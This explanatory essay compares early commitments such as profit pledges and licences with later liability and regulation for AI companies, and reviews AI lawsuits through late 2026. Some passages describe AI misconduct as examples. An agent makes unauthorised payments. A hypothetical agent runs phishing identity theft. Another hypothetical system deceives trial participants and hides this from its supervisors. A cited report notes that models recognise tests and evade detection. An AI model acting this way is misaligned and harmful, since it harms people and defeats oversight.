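# Holding AI companies to account before or after the fact: early commitments compared with later liability and regulation

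## What it means to hold AI companies to account before or after the fact

An AI company is accountable to the extent that other people can make it answer for what its systems do and what it earns from them. They can arrange this before anyone knows whether the company will cause serious harm or earn an enormous profit, or they can respond afterward. For example, a company might sign a contract today to give away part of any future fortune, or a legislature might tax the fortune once it exists. A regulator might test a system before its release, or a court might order the developer to compensate people it injured. Lawyers and economists studied the same choice in drug safety, pollution and banking long before it came up for AI. In *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, Gersen and Posner (2007) argued that the timing of a law can matter as much as its content because it affects which groups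 bear the costs and when.

The legal terms for the two approaches are *ex ante* ("before the fact") and *ex post* ("after the fact"). Under ex ante accountability, obligations are fixed before the profit or harm they concern appears, while under ex post accountability they are decided or measured afterwards, for example by a court in a lawsuit or a legislature through a new tax. The AI Now Institute, an AI policy research organisation, illustrates ex post accountability with drug makers' liability for harm their products do once they are on sale.

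The Alan Turing Institute's *Accountability in AI*, a guide for teams that build AI systems, instead draws the line between before and after at deployment. "Anticipatory" measures, such as a log of who chose which data features and why, come before deployment, and "remedial" measures, such as an explanation to a rejected job applicant, come after it. Deployment is an awkward boundary for comparing early commitments with later remedies, because a company may sell a system for years before making large profits or injuring anyone, and a promise made in the third year of sales can still come before either.

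### Three dates in the life of an obligation

An obligation has three dates, and "before" and "after" are ambiguous unless one says which date they refer to. On the fixing date, somebody decides what the company will owe, or the formula for calculating it. On the trigger date, something happens that makes the obligation due, such as profits passing a threshold, an accident occurring, or a company seeking to release a product. On the enforcement date, somebody with the power to do so collects the money, imposes a penalty or refuses permission.

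| Arrangement | Fixing date | Trigger date | Enforcement date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit pledge | When the company signs, before any large profit | When profits pass the agreed level | When payment falls due, or later if a court has to order it |
| Negligence suit (a claim that carelessness injured someone) | The general duty of care exists beforehand; a court settles its application and the sum afterwards | When careless conduct injures someone | At judgment or settlement |
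| Licence | When lawmakers or a regulator write the conditions | When the company seeks to release a system | Before release, by refusal; afterwards, by withdrawal |
| Windfall tax | After the profit has appeared | The profit itself, already in the past | When the tax authority collects |
| Performance bond (money or a guarantee that a company lodges in advance and loses if it fails in a duty) | When the company accepts the duty and lodges the bond | When it fails in the duty | Soon after the failure, out of money already set aside |

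The pledge and the windfall tax make the clearest comparison. Both take money from a company after it has grown very rich, but they differ in whether anyone settled the terms beforehand. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) details one proposed pledge, a contract in which an AI firm agrees in advance to donate a rising share of any extremely large profits. A tax on extreme profits would also be ex ante if a legislature passed it before any company earned them, so calling a measure a "contract" or a "tax" does not by itself settle which kind of accountability it is.

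Unlike a pledge, a licence can be enforced while the system is still in the laboratory. Malgieri and Pasquale (2022), in *From Transparency to Justification*, say the present default is to presume that firms' AI is legal until somebody suspects wrongdoing. They propose reversing this presumption, so that a firm would first have to show that its system is secure, accurate and non-discriminatory.

A company that signs a pledge early accepts an obligation before the fact, but the pledge is enforced only after the fact. In a classification of legal methods by their timing, Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, groups contract law with tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, because courts generally step in only after a breach or an injury. Shavell places penalties for dangerous acts that have not yet hurt anyone between prevention and compensation.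 For example, a hotel that operates without sprinklers can be fined whether or not it ever catches fire. A performance bond is meant to close the gap between a pledge and its enforcement by having the company hand over the money, or find a guarantor for it, before it has any reason to resist.

### Why the contrast is one of degree

Liability law, the usual example of accountability after the fact, is public in advance. A developer that releases a model today knows that it owes other people reasonable care and that a court may make it pay if it falls short. It does not know how a judge or jury will apply "reasonable care" to its conduct, or how large the damages will be. Strict liability leaves fewer questions open, mainly whether the company caused the harm and how much it owes, because the company must pay for harm it causes whether or not it was careless.

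*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) is the standard economic analysis of whether to set the law's content before or after people act. A rule, such as a speed limit, is specified before anyone acts. A standard, such as a duty to drive safely, gets much of its content later, when a court applies it to what a driver did. Rules typically take more work to write, while standards tend to take more work to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the courts that later judge them. People are also more likely to behave as lawmakers intend when they can easily find out what the law requires. Kaplow treats the choice of timing as a question of where to spend effort, and the answer depends largely on how often the same situation will recur.

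A profit pledge resembles strict liability because both set the formula in advance and leave the amount to be determined later. A pledge commits a company to paying a stated percentage of its profits, while strict liability makes it pay the full cost of the damage it causes. The pledge leaves less to argue about because the amount is calculated from company accounts, whereas a court has to decide who caused an injury and what the injury was worth. A windfall tax that a legislature creates after the profits arrive is entirely after the fact, since neither the formula nor the amount existed when the company made its decisions.

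*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) distinguishes rule timing, the stage of an algorithm's life that a rule governs, from scrutiny timing, the stage at which somebody checks compliance. The stages are before training (the process in which a model learns from data), between training and deployment, and after deployment. A ban on using race as an input governs the stage before training, but a regulator might check compliance when granting a licence, when inspecting the finished model, or only after the model has produced lopsided results. A rule about outcomes cannot be checked before the system has run. The paper also uses "ex ante" more narrowly than usual, only for rules about what happens before training. It therefore classes a safety test on a finished but unreleased model as "ex interim", even though the test comes before any harm to the public.

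They illustrate the value of the distinction with a lender that chooses between risky and conservative ways of granting credit. In three cases out of four, the lender's data indicate that good economic times are likely, and both the lender and the regulator prefer the risky method. In the fourth, the data show that bad times are certain, and the regulator prefers the conservative method but the lender still prefers the risky one. Without regulation, the regulator's expected benefit is 2 on an arbitrary scale. Banning the risky method leaves that benefit at 2 and cuts the lender's expected profit from 4 to 2.5. A severe penalty for bad outcomes has the same effect, because the lender then avoids risk even when it is worth taking.

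If the regulator instead inspects the lender's choice before deployment, the benefit rises to 2.75 minus the cost of inspection, and the lender keeps a profit of 3.75. If the regulator inspects only when a risky loan policy coincides with bad times, which happens one time in four, the benefit is the same but the expected cost of inspection falls to a quarter of that amount. The best of these arrangements is a hybrid, a rule about earlier conduct that the regulator enforces only after something goes wrong.

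The example depends on the numbers chosen, and Gillis and colleagues point out that a milder penalty for bad outcomes would also steer the lender correctly in this case. Two of its assumptions matter more for AI companies. The first is that society can tolerate the harm that triggers a delayed inspection and that the firm can still be penalized afterwards, since delayed inspection works only under those conditions. The second is that the regulator always carries out the policy it announced. One of the main disputes over early commitments is whether people follow through when the time comes.

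### Profit or harm, company or state

Obligations also differ in what triggers them. Those triggered by profit are meant to share gains. They fall due when the company has money, and nobody needs to prove wrongdoing. When harm is the trigger, the aim is to prevent injuries or compensate for them. Someone usually has to establish who caused what, and the company may be unable to pay. A developer could grow very rich without a serious accident, or cause a disaster before it ever made a profit. In the second case, a pledge of future profits would not help the victims. Nor would evidence that companies keep profit pledges show that they keep safety promises.

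A company can take on an obligation itself, or a state can impose one. The UNSW Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *The Ex Ante Problem and the Ex Post Solution* (2013), a summary of an article on financial markets, combines this distinction with timing in a grid of four boxes. Private parties act early through contracts and late through arbitration, while public bodies act early through regulation and late through adjudication. The article favours broad principles, set early, that public bodies apply later, on the ground that detailed advance rules invite firms to find ways around them. On this grid, a profit pledge is a contract, a licence is regulation and a negligence suit is adjudication. A windfall tax fits less well, because it comes late, like adjudication, but a legislature imposes it.

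Who imposes a duty affects which companies it covers and how strong it is. A voluntary promise requires no legislation, but it covers only the companies willing to make it, on terms they can accept, and it may lack an outside enforcer. A commentary in Just Security (2026), a law and policy publication, argued that AI companies' internal accountability often falls short and that such private systems of rules need effective external mechanisms to work. Unlike most statements on a company's website, a signed contract with an independent counterparty provides one such mechanism.

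### The argument for early obligations

The case for binding AI companies early rests on four premises, all of which appear in some form in O'Keefe and colleagues' work on profits.

1. Responses after the event tend to come late, fall short or meet entrenched opposition.
2. An obligation is cheap to accept while its trigger is unlikely.
3. An obligation accepted early still binds later.
4. People know enough early on to write the obligation well.

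If all four hold, it makes sense to secure obligations from companies now rather than rely on taxes, lawsuits and regulations later. Each can fail separately, with different consequences.

The case for early commitment depends on later responses being slow, inadequate or politically difficult. The AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do*, which draws lessons for AI from the US drug regulator, notes that enforcement often happens long after the harm, too late to repair it. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, points out that those who cause harm may be unable to pay for all of it or may never be sued. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that a company with windfall profits would have vast resources to fight a new tax. Companies may also make their actions harder to undo. Bocconi University's *When to Step in*, a summary of research by the economists Marco Ottaviani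 and Abraham Wickelgren, gives the example of a firm that merges its platform with that of a company it has bought, so that a regulator can no longer easily separate them. If later responses were prompt, adequate and politically feasible, legislators and courts could wait to see how large the profit or harm was and set the obligation to match. Early commitment would then have no advantage to offset being made with less knowledge.

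In the second premise, "cheap" means having a low expected cost, which is the cost of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of owing $10 billion has an expected cost of $10 million. O'Keefe and colleagues infer that time is short, because a company will be less willing to sign once it expects a windfall. If early obligations were not cheap, few companies would volunteer for them, and a state that wanted them would face about as much resistance early as late. The argument might then still support early legislation, but it would no longer support voluntary pledges. A promise can also be cheap for a worse reason, which is that the company doubts anyone will enforce it.

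That possibility makes the third premise critical. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a company with obligations under their contract would be among the most powerful actors in the world, and that it might defeat legal challenges, find loopholes or corrupt officials. If early obligations do not bind later, the company gains goodwill by signing without ever paying the public. This could be worse than no pledge at all. Pledges appeal to companies partly because they may make governments less inclined to tax them heavily, so a pledge that weakened support for a tax and then collapsed would leave the public with neither the promised money nor the tax.

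How much anyone must know in advance depends on what triggers the obligation. The parties to a profit pledge need a threshold, a percentage and a recipient that will still make sense in a changed economy, while those writing a safety duty need some idea of which dangers will arise and which precautions work. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, doubts that lawmakers know enough about AI to do this, because rules made in advance require agreement about the risks and experts disagree profoundly. The resulting rules may be too lax or too strict. Weil argues that liability can operate without such agreement because it responds to injuries that have already occurred. In Shavell's general account, the less the state knows about a danger compared with the companies, the stronger the case for waiting until harm reveals it. But if only the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer, it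 does better to prevent its use. *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* acknowledges that most earlier commentators favoured acting afterwards because governments know more by then, but replies with simulations in which even modest advance information sharply reduces the losses from treating dissimilar parties alike.

If nobody knows enough to write early obligations well, those obligations will commit companies to the wrong conduct or to paying the wrong amount, and the more binding they are, the more damage they will do. A right to revise the terms would limit that damage, but it would also give a company that regrets its promise a chance to weaken it.

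## How liability after harm is meant to prevent it, and when it cannot

The case for binding AI companies early rests partly on the claim that later remedies come too late. Liability is the hardest test of that claim, because courts award damages after an injury but the prospect of paying them can change what a company does beforehand. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has as much reason to prevent a dollar of harm as to save a dollar of its own costs. But a company chooses its precautions based on the damages it expects to pay, which can be much less than the harm it causes.

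### How the prospect of damages changes conduct

Suppose a developer is about to release a system that could cause an accident costing other people $100 million. Without testing, the chance of an accident is 10%. Standard testing costs $2 million and cuts the chance to 4%, while extended testing costs $5 million and cuts it to 3%. Standard testing is best for society because it gives the lowest total of testing costs and expected harm. Extended testing would cost $3 million more than standard testing but prevent only $1 million more in expected harm.

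| Precaution | Cost of testing | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Developer's expected cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard testing | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million | $6 million | $2 million |
| Extended testing | $5 million | $3 million | $8 million | $8 million | $5 million |

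Under strict liability, the developer pays for any accident, however careful it was. Its expected cost therefore equals the cost to society, so it chooses standard testing. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. If courts consider standard testing reasonable, a developer that does this much owes nothing for an accident, so standard testing is again its cheapest choice. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) shows more generally that under either rule, a company takes the precautions that are worth their cost, provided that courts measure harm and care correctly and the company can pay.

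The two rules can lead to different decisions about whether to release the system at all. Under negligence, if the developer tests properly, victims bear the remaining $4 million of expected harm. If the release is worth $3 million to the developer before testing and liability costs, it will release the system and keep $1 million, although the release costs society $6 million. Under strict liability, it would face the full $6 million and would not release the system. In Shavell's terms, negligence controls the level of care but allows too much of the activity.

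Negligence also requires courts to know more than strict liability does, because besides measuring the harm they must work out what care was worth taking and what care the company took. The standard therefore leaves out anything a court cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that negligence would have similar gaps with AI. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. In an AI case, Weil expects, they would probably ask whether the company followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built that kind of system when so little was known about making it safe. Weil adds that this gives companies little reason to invent better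 safety methods, because reasonable care extends only to methods that are already well established.

Negligence is nevertheless the usual rule in the United States. Courts reserve strict liability mainly for "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) the same way.

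Mistakes by courts can also make companies too cautious. Shavell finds that when courts may misjudge how careful a company was, it tends to take more care than is worthwhile to avoid being wrongly blamed. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable litigation also discourages useful activity, and that safety standards set in advance can restore it by making clear what companies must do to avoid being penalized.

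### Four considerations that favour liability or regulation

In the 1984 article *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell identified four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation is the better way to control a risk:

- whether the company or the state knows more about the danger
- whether the company can pay for the harm
- whether it may escape being sued
- how much each system costs to run

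Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health and the environment call for direct regulation. Frontier AI has features of both kinds of risk.

The main argument for liability is that companies know more about their own risks than regulators do. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) assumes that the regulator cannot see how dangerous each company is and has to set one standard for all of them. In the model, companies that pose less than the average risk then take too much care, and the more dangerous ones take too little. Under liability, each company adjusts its care to its own risk. AI developers know things about their systems that no regulator knows, since they train them, test them and watch how customers use them.

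But even a developer that knows more than the regulator can know too little about its model's risks to prevent harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that evidence about AI risks emerges slowly and that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous capability can go undetected. Regulation has the advantage where only the state knows of a danger, as in Shavell's insecticide example. A government institute that tests models from several developers, or has access to classified intelligence about attackers, might know of some AI risks that developers do not.

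Liability costs less to run than regulation when accidents are rare, because trials take place only after someone is harmed, whereas a regulator must inspect even companies that never hurt anyone. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell's 2005 survey cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. For frontier AI, this suggests that liability is better suited to unlikely accidents with identifiable victims than to small harms spread over millions of users, each of whom would need to prove a loss.

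Small, scattered harms also make it easier for a company to avoid being sued. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident is certain to cost the victim $100 unless the injurer spends $1 on precautions, which would cut its probability to 1%. Suing would cost the victim $200, so the victim will not sue and the injurer does not spend the dollar. If the injurer had expected a suit, the total expected cost would have been $4, including the cost of the rare lawsuit, instead of $100. A class action, in which many victims sue together, can make such claims worth bringing, but only if the victims know what hurt them. A fraud victim deceived by a cloned voice may never learn which company's model produced it.

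Courts could in principle raise damages to make up for the times injurers are not held liable. If courts hold injurers liable only half the time, doubling the damages makes the expected payment equal to the harm. The general rule is to multiply the harm by 1/q, where q is the chance that an injurer is held liable. This works only if the company can afford the larger award, which it cannot when the harm is catastrophic.

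### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Lawyers call someone who owns too little to pay a court award "judgment-proof", and even a wealthy company can be judgment-proof against a large enough claim. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in losses, but the utility can lose no more than it owns. It may therefore build a plant that society would be better off without, and then spend too little on safety.

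The bill that a company expects can be written as:

**Expected bill = p × q × min(H, A) / (1 + r)^L**

Here p is the chance of harm, q is the chance that a court holds the company liable if harm occurs, H is the size of the harm and A is the company's assets. The formula uses min(H, A), the smaller of the two, because the company cannot pay more than it has. The divisor accounts for delay. L is the number of years between the harm and the payment, and r is the company's discount rate, the yearly return it could earn by keeping the money. Shavell's 1983 model contains all of this except the delay.

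If a developer with $10 billion in assets has a system with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, the expected harm is $1 billion. A precaution that removes the risk for $400 million would therefore leave society $600 million better off on average. But the developer can lose no more than its assets, so even if a court would certainly hold it liable and make it pay at once, its expected loss is only 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. The precaution would cost four times that, so the developer might decline it even if it knew the odds exactly.

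Delay and uncertain proof reduce the bill further. If payment comes five years after the harm, the discount rate is 10%, and the victims have an even chance of proving their case, the expected bill falls to $31 million. The table compares this developer with one that could pay for the whole disaster.

| Conditions | Expected bill with $10 billion in assets | Expected bill with $100 billion or more in assets |
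|---|---|---|
| Certain liability, immediate payment | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Five-year delay | $62 million | $621 million |
| Even chance of liability | $50 million | $500 million |
| Five-year delay and even chance of liability | $31 million | $310 million |

The richer company would buy the $400 million precaution if it faced only the delay or only the uncertain proof, but not if it faced both. Wealth therefore does not guarantee deterrence, and a modest improvement in the courts does not guarantee it either when the company is too poor to pay damages. Even if liability were certain and immediate, a developer would need at least $40 billion in assets before the precaution was worth buying. Delay is the easiest of these problems to fix, because a court can cancel its effect by adding interest at the company's own discount rate.

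The figure for assets can also overstate what would be available to compensate victims. Much of an AI company's value can consist of profits that investors expect it to earn, and a disaster might destroy that value just when victims need it.

Shavell finds that negligence suffers less from this problem than strict liability does. Suppose the $400 million precaution only halves the risk, from 1% to 0.5%, and the developer has $60 billion. The precaution is still worthwhile for society, since it prevents $500 million in expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer's expected cost is $600 million if it does nothing and $700 million if it buys the precaution ($400 million for the precaution and $300 million in remaining liability), so it does nothing. Under negligence, buying the precaution frees it from liability altogether, so it spends $400 million to avoid an expected $600 million.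 Most arguments for strict AI liability leave out this advantage, which depends on a court knowing that the precaution existed and was worth its cost. With only $10 billion in assets, the developer would skip the precaution under either rule.

Insurance could in theory pay for harm that exceeds a company's assets, but a judgment-proof company, one that could not pay the full damages itself, has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses that the victims would otherwise have borne. Governments can require insurance for this reason.

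In the 1983 model, whether liability is worth combining with regulation also depends on how much the threat of damages is weakened. If it is only somewhat weakened, the best arrangement is a moderate safety standard for everyone, with liability inducing the more dangerous companies to exceed it. If the threat is very weak, because companies have few assets relative to the harm or are rarely sued, liability adds nothing to a well-chosen standard. On this reasoning, liability can do much to prevent ordinary AI accidents but very little to prevent catastrophes. However, the model assumes that the regulator knows the average risk, and there is no agreed figure for the average risk of an AI catastrophe.

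### Tracing harm to a design choice

The q in the formula depends on what victims must prove. In a negligence case, they must show that the company failed to take a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, expects this to be extremely difficult for people harmed by AI systems, especially since courts do not count refraining from building the system as a reasonable precaution. A developer makes thousands of decisions about training data, methods and safeguards, and even its own engineers may be unable to say which decisions led a model to behave as it did.

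AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, lengthen the chain of causes. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to pay about $31,000 for a corporate sponsorship. He had not authorised the payment, and the developer could not have foreseen that particular deal. A court can say that failures of this general type were foreseeable, but as Yao points out, this establishes that somebody owed a duty of care, not how to divide the blame between user and developer.

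Yao proposes that courts use interaction logs to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. Such logs would help to separate the user's responsibility from the developer's. They would be less useful for identifying the design choice behind the departure, since that choice dates from training, before the log began. California's AB 316 prevents defendants from using a system's autonomy as a complete defence, but victims still have to prove the rest of their case.

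Liability is harder to assign when more companies are involved. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from a US company. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, a local court may have little difficulty holding the local firm liable, but it is unsettled whether the American developer is liable too. The local firm may have few assets, and the developer may be the only party able to change the underlying model.

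Rules of proof can also eliminate the incentive to be careful. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it is more likely than not to have caused the harm. Suppose a large fraud has a 3% chance of happening anyway, and releasing a model raises this to 5%. If the fraud occurs, there is a 40% chance that the model caused it, so the developer never pays, even though it increased the risk by two-thirds. Under proportional liability, which Shavell discusses as an alternative, the developer would pay 40% of the loss whenever the fraud occurred. Its expected payment would then be 2% of the loss, which matches the risk it added. However, the court would have to know both probabilities.

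Legislators can shift some of the burden of proof to companies. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and let courts presume that a company's fault caused the damage. Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024), in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*, judged this insufficient for generative AI because its behaviour is so unpredictable and victims would still have to show fault. They favoured strict liability. The EU never adopted the directive, as Tran notes.

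A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design, SB 358, takes a different approach. It would apply, for example, if a user told an agent to start a profitable internet business and the agent secretly stole people's identities through phishing emails. Under current law, the victims might have to identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the victims showed that the conduct would be wrongful if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. The victims would not need to trace the theft to a design choice.

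### The case for liability despite these limits

The best argument for relying on liability is that legislators do not have to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is. They can write the same strict liability rule whether or not the experts who expect catastrophe are right, because the amount companies pay will depend on how much harm their systems cause. Weil argues that this makes disagreement about AI a reason to use liability.

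The rule also gives companies a reason to act on information that they would not volunteer to a regulator. A company that discovers a cheap way to prevent an accident benefits from using it, even if no official knows about it. Once a company has met a regulatory requirement, it gains little from going further. Weil considers this incentive especially important for AI because nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe, so regulators have no complete list of precautions to impose.

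Liability matters most for people who are not the company's customers. Shavell shows that if buyers could see exactly how risky each product was, they would pay less for dangerous ones, and companies would take proper care even without liability. Bystanders cannot influence a company this way because they buy nothing from it. If an AI agent steals a stranger's identity, the stranger cannot punish its developer by switching to a competitor.

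Despite these advantages, liability still requires someone to estimate the risk, and it moves that task from the regulator to the company. The company's decision depends on the value of p its managers believe. In the earlier example, suppose the company is rich enough to pay for the whole disaster. If its managers put the risk at 0.1% when it is really 1%, they expect damages of $100 million and do not buy the $400 million precaution. Managers who are confident that their system is safe, perhaps because the more worried candidates went to work elsewhere, will not fear damages.

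### Charging for catastrophes through near misses

Better estimates would not be enough for the largest risks, because no company could pay for the harm. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI would come from catastrophes that could not feasibly be compensated. After human extinction, no one would be left to bring or pay a claim. Even a much smaller disaster could bankrupt the company responsible and cause more damage than any plausible insurance policy would cover.

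One solution in economic theory is to charge firms for the risk itself. Shavell describes a firm with $100,000 in assets that has a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm. It could not pay the $1 million, but it could pay a tax of $10,000, which is the expected harm. Weil doubts that governments could administer such a tax on AI, because it is hard to measure how much risk a particular action adds. Weil instead proposes waiting until a system causes a limited harm that could easily have been much worse, then making the company pay for the catastrophe it risked as well as the injury it caused. The company would pay for the risk through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation.

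The proposal's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it struggles to recruit volunteers honestly, it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors. Suppose that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 in harm, for a total of $10 million, and that the court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive a share of this, $20 million, as punitive damages in addition to the $100,000. The company could therefore pay for its share of the catastrophic risk before a catastrophe bankrupted it or closed the courts.

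Existing US law makes such damages hard to obtain. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, which victims of AI accidents could rarely prove. They are also reluctant to award sums many times larger than the compensation, and in the clinical trial the ratio would be 200 to 1. Weil argues that these restrictions are poorly suited to making companies bear the risks they create, and that state courts could relax them. But there is no precedent for calculating punitive damages from injuries that never happened, and Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to allow it.

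A deeper difficulty is that the jury has to choose the 0.2% figure, even though liability was attractive because nobody had to settle in advance how likely a catastrophe was. If the jury chose 0.002%, the punitive award would fall from $2 billion to $20 million. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends at least implicitly on such an estimate, and that a jury makes its estimate after a specific system has failed in a revealing way. The jury would know more than a regulator did before the release, but one deceptive clinical trial is weak evidence of whether the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster was one in 500 or one in 50,000, and expert witnesses would disagree about this in court, as experts already do elsewhere.

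The proposal also depends on near misses being common enough. If the developer had thought a failure like the clinical trial only 10% likely, a $2 billion award would have had an expected cost of $200 million when it made its decision. To make it bear the full risk, the court would have to award $20 billion, which might again be more than the company owns. Weil accepts that the scheme works badly if companies expect few near misses, and that the cheapest ways of preventing small accidents may do little to prevent large ones. In a reply to a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also acknowledged that companies could work to eliminate near misses while leaving most of the catastrophic risk in place. The suggested safeguard is to base the award heavily on how far preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk, but this gives the jury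 another uncertain quantity to estimate.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, whose article Weil was answering, worry that court-made law will develop too slowly for frontier AI, and they would use liability mainly to fill gaps until regulation is in place. Weil agrees that courts are slow, since they cannot announce a policy before they have a case to decide, and therefore wants legislatures to establish strict liability and the new punitive damages in advance. This is a substantial concession to early accountability. The amount a company owed would still depend on later events, but lawmakers would have to pass the rule before the harm, while the danger was still in dispute. According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), the version of the proposal that Weil presented in 2026 also included insurance requirements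 that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities.

### Harms that damages do not reach

Liability can fail to deter some harms even when the company is solvent and everyone knows what happened. Money cannot replace a life, and courts often base damages for a death on the victim's lost earnings. Shavell notes that this leads to low awards for children, whose earnings lie far in the future, and for the elderly. The awards may meet the survivors' financial needs, but they are too small to deter. Shavell proposes adding a fine payable to the state, so that the company pays for the full loss regardless of what the family receives.

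Other harms have no plaintiff with a valid claim. Weil includes political disinformation and election interference here, because the damage falls on the public as a whole. Competition between developers can also cause harm indirectly. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese laboratories catch up, OpenAI responds by moving faster and with less care, and one of its systems then injures people. Meta's decision contributed to the injury, but no court would plausibly hold Meta liable, because too many independent choices came in between. Weil concludes that the open release of powerful models may need direct regulation.

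National borders limit liability further. A victim in one country may win a judgment that courts in the developer's country will not enforce. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that it is politically feasible. Tran observes that a catastrophe could cause more harm than any single state could compensate, leaving victims without a remedy even if their own government wanted to pay in the company's place.

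## What lawsuits over AI harms have shown

Liability deters a company only if it expects courts to hold it liable, has the money to pay, and cannot delay payment for too long. Lawsuits against AI companies since 2024 provide some evidence on each condition. The table lists the main dates in a wrongful-death suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, three sets of suits against OpenAI, and a copyright suit against Anthropic.

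| Case | Harm | Filing | First major ruling | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | 28 February 2024 | 22 October 2024 | 21 May 2025 | Settlement agreed in January 2026; amount and payment date not public |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | 11 April 2025 | 26 August 2025 | None known | None known |
| Tumbler Ridge suits against OpenAI | February 2026 | Seven in April 2026, 30 more by early September | None known | None known |
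| Eight state suits against OpenAI | Continuing | 14 October 2026 | None known | None known |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | 2021 and 2022 | 19 August 2024 | 23 June 2025 | First instalment due by early October 2025 |

Bereaved families have sued quickly, within eight months of the death in Garcia's case and within five in the Raines'. Most of the delay comes after filing. Garcia's case took 15 months from the death to reach a ruling on whether it could go ahead, and almost two years to reach a settlement. That is a long time in an industry that releases new models every few months, but at a discount rate of 10% a year, a two-year delay makes a payment only about 17% cheaper for the company. The uncertainty over whether claimants will win, and whether anyone will be able to pay them, matters more than the delay.

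### The Garcia case

Character.AI lets people chat with bots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, or create their own. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of talking to Character.AI chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology. Garcia alleged that an emotionally manipulative chatbot drew Setzer into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to the summary of her complaint in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026).

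The case depended largely on whether the law would treat the chatbot as a product. American courts can hold the maker of a defective product strictly liable for injuries, but they have generally refused to apply that rule to ideas in books, films and games. Character.AI argued that its chatbots' words were speech protected by the US Constitution. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, rejected the company's request to dismiss the whole case. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech.

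The ruling therefore allowed claimants to sue over the app that delivers a chatbot's output, but it did not make the output itself a product. This helps claimants because a missing age check is easier to show than which decision in training led a model to write a particular sentence. But on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so Garcia would still have had to prove at trial that the design was defective and that it caused her son's death. A trial judge's decision also does not bind other courts.

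That trial never took place. Character.AI agreed in early 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent. Google joined the settlement. The parties did not disclose the terms, including how much the families received and which company paid. Jones reports that the Garcia case was dismissed in October 2026, the month Character.AI went bankrupt.

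### What claimants can recover from Character.AI

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a US company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court application in which the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

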